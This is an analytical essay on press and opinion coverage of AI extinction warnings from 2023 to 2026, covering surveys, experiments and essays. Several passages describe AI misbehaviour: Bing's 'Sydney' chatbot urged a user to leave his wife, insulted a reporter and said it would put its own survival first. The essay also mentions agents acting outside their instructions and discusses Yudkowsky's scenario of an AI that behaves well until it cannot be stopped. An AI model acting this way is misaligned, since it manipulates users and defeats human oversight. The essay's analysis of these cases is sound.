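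The letter's signatories worried about false information, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power, and some feared extinction. James Koppel argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both its request and the reasons for it were wrong. Both signed because they wanted someone to slow down or pay attention. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of brain science, thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would.

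These answers can't show what most signatories believed. Only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, and the students had deliberately written to nearly every early signatory from MIT. Neither questionnaire asked directly about extinction, and the students give no count for "a large majority". But the interviews do show that signing the letter was poor evidence that someone feared human extinction. A newspaper that presented the letter as a warning of humanity's destruction from more than a thousand experts was wrong about some of them.

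### Hinton's interview

On 1 May The New York Times published Cade Metz's interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. Hinton had not signed the letter, because he didn't want to criticize Google or other companies while he still worked at Google. He now warned that people would soon be unable to tell real pictures from fake ones, that AI would take over jobs, and that systems that wrote and ran their own code might later threaten humanity. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but he no longer did.

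Editors could build quite different stories from this list. Fortune (2023) put Hinton's regret about his life's work in its headline, along with the "bad actors" who might misuse AI, which presented people as the danger. A headline about the self-written code would have shifted the danger to the machines.

In a tweet quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), Hinton objected that Metz had implied in the Times that he left in order to criticize Google. He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which had "acted very responsibly". Hinton's correction changes the cause of the problem, in Entman's sense, from Google's conduct to the technology itself, whoever built it.

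### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, said in its statement of 30 May that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in The New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed the statement, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

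The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told Roose that the text was only 22 words long so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign it. He said a list of 30 proposals "dilutes the message". The short text avoided the problem with the March letter, which was long enough for people to reject most of its lines. It also left reporters with very little to explain. Unlike the March letter, it named no cause or remedy, and it gave no probability, date or account of how AI might kill everyone. Roose remarked that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen".

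Headlines about the 2023 AI extinction statement described its signatories differently. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called them "Top AI Scientists", The New York Times called them "Industry Leaders", and *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), from Germany's international broadcaster DW, called them executives. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote that "industry professionals" had issued "yet another warning". All these descriptions were accurate, since both scientists and executives had signed, but readers are likely to ask about the evidence when a warning comes from scientists and about the companies' motives when it comes from executives.

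Headlines also made the claim stronger. The signatories had said that extinction deserved the same priority as nuclear war, which doesn't necessarily mean that the two are equally likely. The Independent's headline was "AI same risk as nuclear wars, experts warn". The newspaper was only partly to blame, because the centre's own press release had described the risk of extinction as "on Scale with Nuclear War".

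The press release also contained a line about the need to address harm that AI was already doing, and DW quoted a preamble about "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks". Roose gave one paragraph to people who worried more about biased and incorrect answers, calling them "some skeptics". Kapoor and Narayanan had criticized another Times article for the same phrase the year before.

### Who spoke in the British press

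For *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) collected British articles that mentioned extinction or an AI takeover in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. She found 196 in 33 newspapers, slightly more than one a day in total, with a peak in May. Most mentioned the danger only in passing.

She then analysed five articles in detail. They typically quoted a famous person's warning and then moved on to topics such as competition with China or Scottish industry. None devoted much space to how a catastrophe might happen. Musk, Altman and Hinton were among the most prominent names, and every source was a man from a rich country. One of the few women in the articles appeared because someone had misused her picture. The writers tended to group academics and executives together as "experts", and only one, in a Guardian guest essay,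 questioned the motives of those giving the warnings.

Five articles are too few to show how common any of this was, and Horváthová chose them to represent a range of views. She says she opposes the focus on distant dangers. She also names Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute, although Fortune names the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as co-founders. Her finding about men is still believable, because Nerlich's much longer list of leading voices is also entirely male. But other coverage of these events did include women, mostly as critics of the warnings.

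### The distraction argument

Several of those critics had a particular reason to object to the pause letter, because its first footnote cited their paper on stochastic parrots. On 31 March Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major published a reply. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quoted them as agreeing with some recommendations, such as watermarks, but finding them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru's research institute summarized their position that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations" and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and the exploitation of workers. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Mitchell as saying, "Ignoring active harms right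 now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

The full argument has four steps:

1. Newspapers, readers and lawmakers have limited attention.
2. Extinction warnings take a large share of it.
3. Immediate harms, such as discrimination and fraud, therefore get less.
4. This suits AI companies.

Parts of this argument predate ChatGPT. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing problems. After Hinton's interview, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science" and pointed out that other experts had described AI's present risks for years. European researchers made a similar case in The Conversation.

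The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms appeared most prominently in a June 2023 editorial in the scientific journal Nature, titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. They wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

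Newspapers have limited space and reporters have limited time, so articles on extinction could have displaced articles on present harms, such as bias in mortgage software. But the space for AI was growing very fast, so they could instead have displaced articles on other subjects, such as cryptocurrency or football. Extinction warnings may also have led editors to assign more reporters to AI. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an essay in Time, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued that talking about doomsday is no reason to stop talking about present harms.

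The evidence that warnings of extinction took up a large share of coverage is fairly weak. Allaham and colleagues found threats to humanity in only about 7 per cent of the articles that reported some harm from AI. In one of their six regions, 50.9 per cent of such articles covered harm to society and 32.9 per cent covered legal problems and violations of rights, compared with 6.7 per cent for threats to humanity. But these averages cover almost three years, and the share for threats to humanity must have been much higher in the days after 30 May 2023.

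Ryazanov and colleagues found a higher figure. After ChatGPT's launch, about a quarter of the sentences they read that presented AI as a danger concerned humanity's existence, down from about a third before the launch. Extinction was mentioned more often than before, but mentions of other dangers grew faster.

Immediate harms clearly didn't disappear from the news. Crime, cheating and lost jobs all came up more often in those sentences after the launch, and Bloomberg published its test of Stable Diffusion in June 2023, within weeks of the extinction statement. Immediate harms might have received still more coverage without the warnings, but nobody appears to have measured that. A researcher could compare how often newspapers covered bias or fraud before and after each of the three events, although other news from the same weeks would make the result harder to interpret.

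Warnings of extinction could benefit AI companies. Altman supported government licences for makers of the largest models, and a start-up might find a licence harder to obtain than OpenAI would. Lewis Liu, a Financial Times reader, complained that leading AI companies were shouting "fire" in an empty theatre and then turning up with the fire engine. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the statement, questioned whether the executives meant it. It argued that if they thought existing systems or their successors might soon kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres.

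Developers who warned about AI while building it could have answered that a company that shuts down leaves the field to its competitors. Benjamin Kuipers, one of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, thought a pause was unlikely, partly because companies didn't trust each other to observe it. That reasoning would explain why someone might sincerely fear a technology and keep building it, but it is also convenient for anyone who profits from building it.

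*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, doubts that extinction warnings caused the boom in investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the faster development that followed made people more afraid. The paper notes that companies show strong concern about immediate harms when these affect their brands, but it accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from present problems. Even if companies benefited from the warnings, that wouldn't show that the warnings were false or that Hinton had the companies' interests in mind.

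The philosopher Huw Price rejected the Nature editorial for a different reason. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers warned in 1986 that cold weather could make its seals fail, managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far higher. In one survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5 per cent.

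Price's rule puts the burden of proof on those who would set the danger aside, and *Nature*'s editors didn't meet it. The rule is less useful for deciding how a newspaper should divide its coverage between extinction and fraud, because even a very serious risk may produce little news on most days. Price also wasn't neutral, since he had founded the Cambridge centre with Rees and Tallinn.

### An experiment on readers

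*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, on whether extinction warnings make people care less about immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing similar across topics, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times.

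Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. As expected, the extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If warnings distract people, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of immediate harms. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

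| Rating of immediate harms | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six numbers is negative. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many raises the odds of finding a difference by chance. After they corrected for this, only the first number, +0.18, remained statistically significant. The one clear effect, then, was that extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms.

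The 0.42-point drop narrowly missed statistical significance and is the study's best evidence of distraction, but it didn't recur in the larger experiment a month later. That experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which is hard to reconcile with a real drop of 0.42. Still, the published conclusion that the warnings "do not distract" is a little too firm. Elsewhere in the paper, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

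The experiment also tests a weaker form of competition than the one critics had in mind. A participant can give both extinction and discrimination a ten, but an editor can't lead the front page with both. The participants read five headlines in one sitting, whereas newspaper readers saw such stories for months. Nobody in the experiment was an editor, a legislator or the head of a foundation, who might have to fund one kind of research at the expense of another. Hoes and Gilardi's results show that a few extinction headlines are unlikely to lower ordinary readers' concern about immediate harms, but they provide almost no evidence about what editors chose to publish.

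### The charge of panic

Some critics thought that newspapers had exaggerated all the dangers of AI, including the immediate ones. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, accused journalists of uncritically publicising a small, well-funded movement. She developed the charge in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, written with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute. They argue that a technopanic, or public alarm about a new technology that far exceeds the real danger, leads to bad laws. Both institutes favour light regulation of technology, so they have an interest in this conclusion, just as the Center for AI Safety has an interest in the opposite one.

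The "impending danger" headlines that Roe and Perkins counted, the Musk Foundation's money and the thin explanations in Horváthová's five articles all support part of the charge. A reader could easily have learned that famous people were frightened without learning why.

But a panic requires alarm out of proportion to the danger, so critics have to show that the danger is small as well as describe the coverage. Many of the people best placed to judge disagreed with them. According to the Center for AI Safety, the signatories of the May statement included Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the two people who wrote the standard textbook on AI; the most cited scholar in computer security; and professors from Chinese universities.

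The signatories' expertise is limited evidence for the warning, because knowing how to build a neural network doesn't make someone good at predicting what societies will do with it. Other leading researchers, such as LeCun, did not sign. In July 2023, The Washington Post quoted critics who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research". With experts this divided, newspapers were right to report the warning as serious, but they could have served readers better by explaining the reasons behind it and naming the researchers who rejected it.

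### September 2026

Jacob Coxon revived the arguments of 2023 when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Hopkins (2026) reported the next day in a personal newsletter, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, that the post had 104 million views and that The Wall Street Journal had covered it within hours.

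Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, rather than fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. The pause letter had made both points, describing an "out-of-control race" and objecting to "unelected tech leaders". Like Hinton, Coxon attracted attention by leaving, but he blamed his former employer and Hinton did not.

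Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His reply went further than the statement of May 2023, which had included no probability or date, and whose signatories from the companies had not said that their own work was off course.

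Hubinger's 10 per cent is a personal judgement, so it adds little to earlier surveys of researchers. His remark about the missing plan is stronger evidence, because he was describing work he directs. Reporters in 2026 also had more than predictions to write about. In spring 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell could say only that GPT-4 had limited ability to carry out complex plans and that later models might do better. By September 2026 AI agents were carrying out such plans, and newspapers had reported cases of them acting outside their instructions. Those failures don't show that AI will kill everyone, but they make one step in the argument much less speculative.

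The dispute over whether the warnings distracted from other harms also continued. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published that month, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review counts Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals become distracted, but treats the effects on funding, regulation and public agendas as an open question.

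Coxon's resignation is hard to reconcile with the claim that such warnings serve AI companies. He said he was leaving the industry, and an accusation of gambling with people's lives reflects badly on either employer. Hubinger's reply could have hurt or helped Anthropic. He admitted that the company had no solution to a danger it was helping to create, but he also told the public that it was doing its best, which could make it look more honest than its competitors.

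## What columns, guest essays and editorials argued

News reports on the extinction warnings seldom explained the reasoning behind them, but opinion writers had more room to do so. The guest essays by Khan, Schneier and Kissinger dealt with power. Other writers asked whether a chatbot understands anything, why its makers kept going if they were frightened, and whose interests they served. A few of these pieces became news themselves.

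### Who wrote the opinion pieces

In Sweden, academics wrote more opinion pieces about AI than any other group, and politicians seldom used theirs to warn of its dangers. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the debate and opinion sections of leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 pieces that mentioned AI, but only 74 were really about it. An economist, a computer scientist and a political scientist divided the 74 between them and classified the main risk, if any, in each piece's argument. They counted concrete problems in the present or near future, such as unreliable facial recognition, as short-term risks, and hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence as long-term risks.

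| Writers | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk | All pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 | 31 |
| People in business | 1 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Business and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Non-governmental organizations | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| All | 11 | 31 | 32 | 74 |

The last column is the sum of the other three. The paper's own totals for the four smaller groups differ from these sums by one or two pieces, which doesn't affect the pattern.

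In Swedish opinion pages, eleven pieces, about 15 per cent, centred on a long-term risk. They came mostly from mathematicians, economists and philosophers, and none was by a computer scientist. One mathematician wrote four of them, so the share partly reflects how much one person wrote. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite led the debate. Academics working alone wrote 42 per cent of all the pieces, more than any other group but less than half. The three coders each read different pieces, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed.

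The argument that extinction warnings distract from other harms appeared in the Swedish press before the pause letter came out. On 18 February 2023 the Gothenburg daily Göteborgs-Posten ran a piece accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it ran another whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Moa Johansson, a computer scientist who co-wrote the second piece, later became a researcher on the Swedish study, and a colleague coded her piece.

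Opinions from Spanish politicians were even rarer. González-Arias and López-García (2023), in *ChatGPT*, studied 176 articles from five Spanish newspapers in ChatGPT's first 100 days. They collected 106 statements of opinion from each paper, using news reports as well as opinion pieces. The most common subject was the need to regulate and control AI (22.9 per cent), followed by ChatGPT's limitations (21.7 per cent) and its abilities (18.6 per cent). Researchers supplied 38 per cent of the statements, and the articles' own writers almost as many. Spanish politicians, who would have to pass any national law, supplied 0.8 per cent, or about four of the 530 statements.

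González-Arias and López-García describe the newspapers' attitude as rather negative and distrustful. They didn't rate each statement as positive or negative, though, and nearly 29 per cent of the statements concerned what ChatGPT could do or how important an innovation it was. The study covers the debate only up to 9 March 2023, before the pause letter, when the main complaint was that ChatGPT couldn't tell true from false.

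Opinion pieces about ChatGPT in two Portuguese newspapers were gloomier than news articles, but not gloomy overall. Essenfelder (2024), in *Boas notícias, más opiniões* ("good news, bad opinions"), used software to detect emotions in 53 articles about ChatGPT that Público and Expresso published in January and February 2023. Of the 27 news articles, 18 showed joy, surprise or both, and 6 showed anger, fear or both. Of the 26 opinion pieces, 12 fell into each group. The remaining articles showed a mixture or no emotion. The data support only the "good news" half of the title, and with so few articles, the gap between news and opinion could be due to chance.

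The only statistically significant difference between opinion and news is that eight opinion pieces combined anger with fear, compared with one news article. Essenfelder tested this combination after noticing that it stood out among 16, and with that many, one is fairly likely to stand out by chance. He adds that the positive news articles were mostly about business and the negative opinion pieces mostly about politics and society. A reporter and a columnist writing on the same subject might have sounded much alike.

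### One long conversation with "Sydney"

Kevin Roose wrote in The New York Times that the new Bing's chatbot had left him "deeply unsettled", a week after writing that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. He had talked to the chatbot for two hours on the evening of 14 February 2023. When he asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide, it produced messages about wanting to be free, powerful and alive. It then wrote that its name was Sydney and that it loved him, and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. The Times put the column on its front page and published the whole transcript online.

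Roose knew that the model was predicting words and didn't claim it was sentient. He had been worrying about factual errors, but these now seemed to him less serious than the chance that such a system would learn to influence people and talk some of them into harming themselves or others.

Microsoft's first defence was that such conversations were rare. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice-president, said there had been "literally a handful of examples" among what he called a million tester previews, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023). But most of those testers had asked a few questions and stopped. Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post to testers, that about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. If each of the million previews was a conversation, about 10,000 were that long. The company didn't publish how many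 of those went wrong, and the handful of cases that reached the newspapers is a poor estimate.

The second defence was that Roose had provoked the chatbot. Mollman (2023), in *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, notes that Roose admitted pushing the system out of its comfort zone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that the further a user teases a chatbot "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality. This explains the lines about freedom, which Roose had more or less requested, but it explains the rest less well. When he changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot listed things to consider, then returned to "I just want to love you". With the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien, the chatbot complained about press coverage of its mistakes, then insulted him repeatedly and ended by comparing him to Hitler,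 Pol Pot and Stalin.

None of this shows that a hidden personality called Sydney existed. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discuss a similar message in which Bing's chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. They argue that the software has no agenda of its own and is playing a character, or more strictly a blend of possible characters that would fit the conversation so far. Training text contains many machines that long to escape, so a speech by one of them is a likely response to a question about a shadow self.

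On this reading, the chatbot has no mind, but Roose's worry remains because a chatbot can urge a lonely person to leave a marriage whether or not there is any intent behind its words.

Later research suggests that Roose had found a general weakness, though his evidence came from a single evening. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026) used other language models to play the user in long conversations with three open-weight chatbots, and measured how far each chatbot's internal activity moved away from the pattern typical of a helpful assistant. All three drifted consistently in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about AI, and Roose's conversation had elements of both. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which an older model talking to itself drifted significantly within eight rounds. These measurements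 don't show how often a drifting chatbot becomes hostile or amorous, and Microsoft never published a count that would.

The night before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft said in a post that trouble tended to arise in sessions of 15 or more questions, GeekWire reported. Within days it limited testers to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. By 8 March it had raised these limits to 10 and 120, according to Digital Trends (2023).

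A cap on length ends a conversation before it goes wrong, but it doesn't change what the model would have written next. It was still a sensible emergency measure for a search engine, since most people found their answer within five exchanges. Scott's remark that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab" is harder to accept, because Roose found it in one evening with no special equipment, and Microsoft could have paid someone to do the same. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton told the public radio network NPR that this wasn't a responsible way to release a product to so many people.

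### Chomsky and the stubborn John

Roose feared how a chatbot's words might affect people. Three weeks later, on 8 March 2023, the same newspaper published *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a guest essay by the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. The essay denied that chatbots understand the words they produce.

A child, they wrote, works out the grammar of a language quickly and unconsciously from very little speech, while a language model needs an immense amount of text. From this they inferred that the child acquires rules, whereas the model picks up which words tend to go together. They also argued that intelligence consists in explaining, and that an explanation covers what could *not* happen as well as what does. Anyone can predict that an apple will fall if you open your hand, but explaining the fall means saying why any such object would fall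 and what would have to be different for it not to. They wrote that language models can learn real languages and ones no human could speak with equal ease, and so cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible. The models' predictions, in their view, would "always be superficial and dubious".

They gave the example of "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that nobody can reason with John. They suggested that a program relying on surface patterns might take it to mean that John is too stubborn to talk to other people. It would fill in a missing object after "talk to", as it would after "ate" in "John ate", which means that John ate something.

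The essay reports no test of this sentence. Readers who tried it on ChatGPT soon reported that the model interpreted it correctly, and later models can also explain the grammar. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues found evidence against the claim about impossible languages. They trained small language models on English and on altered versions that no community could speak, including one with the words of every sentence shuffled, and the models learned ordinary English more easily.

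Explanation involves showing what could not be otherwise, and a mathematical proof is about as clear a case of that as there is. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs, and models have improved greatly since. Given this progress, it was rash to write "always" in March 2023.

The essay's point about children has held up better. By about age 13, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). People and language models clearly don't learn language in the same way. But how two systems learn doesn't settle what they can do afterwards, and the essay inferred one from the other with little argument.

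Defenders of the essay can coherently argue that a model which gives the right answer about John still doesn't understand it, because understanding requires human-like rules. But then a wrong answer isn't evidence that a model lacks understanding either, and the essay's main example was a wrong answer.

They also complained that ChatGPT had no morals. When asked whether it would be right to transform Mars so that people could live there, it set out various considerations and declined to take a side. This answer reflected OpenAI's training, as did the one Clarence Page got when he asked the chatbot about Donald Trump.

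### Builders who were afraid

In *This Changes Everything*, published on 12 March 2023, New York Times columnist Ezra Klein focused more on the people developing AI than on the technology. He described developers in the San Francisco area who thought their work might end in catastrophe but continued it anyway. He wrote that he often asked them why and that, after some pressing, many gave an answer that seemed to come from the AI's point of view. They said they felt a responsibility to bring a new form of intelligence into the world.

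Klein thought society had to either adapt much faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow down, and he doubted that even doing both would be enough. Individual restraint wouldn't work, because each company and country feared that another would go first.

Klein's evidence for what developers believed came mainly from his own conversations. He gave no names or numbers, only an assurance that he had heard this often enough to say so, and readers couldn't check it at the time. Part of it became public within three months, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and went on training models. Klein's word is still the only evidence for the stranger part, that developers felt a duty to the machines, and competition and money explain the same behaviour without it.

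The one number he cited came from a 2022 survey of AI experts. Their median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that humanity would fail to control AI and, as a result, die out or permanently lose its power. He asked readers whether they would work on a technology if they believed that.

### Half the engineers

Twelve days later the same figure opened another guest essay in the Times. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote it with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who had founded the Center for Humane Technology to campaign against the harms of social media. They asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it had said there was a 10 per cent chance it would crash and kill everyone. They wrote that technology companies were racing to put all of humanity on that plane. As evidence, they said that "over 700 top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI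 companies had answered a survey, and that half had put the risk at 10 per cent or more.

AI Impacts, a research group, ran the survey in 2022. It wrote to about 4,270 people who had published papers the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main conferences on machine learning, and received 738 answers, a response rate of 17 per cent. It asked researchers about catastrophe in three different ways.

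| What researchers had to estimate | Median answer |
|---|---|
| The chance that machines better than people at every task would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction | 5% |
| The chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power | 5% |
| The chance that people's inability to control future AI would cause the same outcome | 10% |

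Klein's essay and the aeroplane comparison both used the third question, which had the highest median. AI Impacts asked only some participants that question, and 162 answered. The figure "over 700" refers to everyone who took part in the survey.

The median probability given for AI destroying humanity through loss of control was twice the median for AI destroying humanity in any way, though the first can't be more likely than the second. This may be chance, since different people answered the two questions, or mentioning a cause may have made the disaster easier to picture. Either way, the answers were rough impressions, and someone who answered "10 per cent" had probably not ruled out 3 or 20.

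The essay's figure of "half" is supported by more than the 162 answers. On the first question, 48 per cent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, though a quarter gave zero, which readers could not tell from the essay. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave 10 per cent or more, depending on the wording. The low response rate remains a problem, because if everyone who ignored the 2022 survey would have given less than 10 per cent, the true share would be about 8 per cent. That is an extreme assumption, and the researchers who were too busy to reply may just as well have been the worried ones.

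The essay goes furthest beyond its source when it compares the researchers with engineers. Conference authors include students, university staff and people who work on image compression or the theory of statistics. Most had not built the models that the essay was about. An aircraft engineer who predicts a crash has tested the aircraft and knows how earlier ones failed, while the researchers were guessing about machines that did not exist and that they thought had an even chance of arriving by about 2059.

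The main point of the comparison still holds despite these problems. Few people would board a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing, or even a 1 per cent chance, so it makes little difference whether the median was 5 or 10. That the experts were guessing isn't reassuring either, because their guesses could be too low. The essay asks whether you would still board, but the risk from AI is harder to avoid than a flight, because people who want nothing to do with AI would still share the consequences. This difference strengthens the essay's argument.

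### Yudkowsky's case for a shutdown

Most of the writers who feared catastrophe asked for a delay, but Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for AI development to stop. He had worked on the dangers of superhuman AI for two decades and had founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter became public, Time magazine published his essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He hadn't signed the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little.

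If anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, he wrote, the likeliest result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't know how to make an AI care about people, or about anything else they choose.
2. An AI that doesn't care about people will use the world, including what people need to live, for its own ends.
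3. People would lose a conflict with something much more intelligent than they are, as a child would lose at chess to the best program.
4. They would therefore have to get the first such system right, because nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

Even executives and researchers who disagree with Yudkowsky concede much of the first step, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic did in September 2026. People disagree mainly about the fourth. Engineers normally make things safe by watching them fail, and AI companies do this all the time. When Microsoft's chatbot Sydney misbehaved, for example, the company noticed and nobody died. If AI improves gradually, developers may learn enough from weak systems to control stronger ones.

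Yudkowsky answers that lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones. A weak system with the wrong aims fails visibly, but a strong one could behave well for as long as its makers can switch it off, so they would first see it fail when it was too late to stop it. Nobody can test this directly without building the strong system. This is the central disagreement between him and the more optimistic people in the field, but the essay gives it only a few lines.

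His remedy attracted more attention than his reasoning. He wanted a worldwide, indefinite ban on large training runs with no exception for armies, a limit on computing power that would fall as training became more efficient, and a record of every specialized chip sold. He argued that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. The next day a Fox News reporter quoted his line about everyone dying to the White House press secretary.

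The passage describes states enforcing an agreement, as they already do or threaten to do over nuclear weapons, though some readers took it as a call to violence. A fairer objection is that Yudkowsky's policy depends on his confidence as well as his argument. Someone who is nearly sure that AI will kill everyone should accept a considerable risk of nuclear war to prevent it. For the median researcher in the 2022 survey, whose estimate was 5 per cent, accepting the same risk could be a terrible choice. Time gave its readers little help in judging how much confidence the argument deserved. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out the full case in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025.

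### Naomi Klein on whose interests the promises served

Naomi Klein, who had written books against corporate power and on climate change, was suspicious of the promises made for AI. Her essay *AI machines aren't "hallucinating". But their makers are* appeared in The Guardian on 8 May 2023. Engineers say a chatbot "hallucinates" when it produces falsehoods. Klein disliked the word because it suggests a mind, much as Gebru and Mitchell had disliked talk of sentience, and she applied it to AI executives instead. They were hallucinating, she wrote, when they claimed that AI would solve the climate crisis, help governments make wise decisions and free people from dull work, and that the public could trust their companies not to break the world on the way.

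She argued that these promises served to make it easier to accept what she regarded as the largest theft in history, in which the richest companies took the writing, pictures and recordings that people had put online and locked them inside products for sale.

Klein's strongest example was climate change. Governments have known for decades that they need to burn less coal, oil and gas, but they have failed to do it because powerful industries and their political allies resist. A cleverer machine would repeat advice that they already ignore. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres accounted for about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity use and that their consumption would more than double by 2030. The agency also calculated that existing AI applications could reduce emissions from energy by about 5 per cent in 2035 if industries adopted them widely, but it saw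 nothing under way to ensure that they would. This is close to Klein's point that the will to use existing tools is missing.

Klein's argument is weaker where people really do lack knowledge. Biologists had tried for half a century to predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequence, and a lack of knowledge held them back, not lobbying. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem, and two of its makers shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Klein didn't deny that AI could be useful in a different economy. But showing who gains from a promise doesn't show that it is false, and each of the four promises needs its own evidence.

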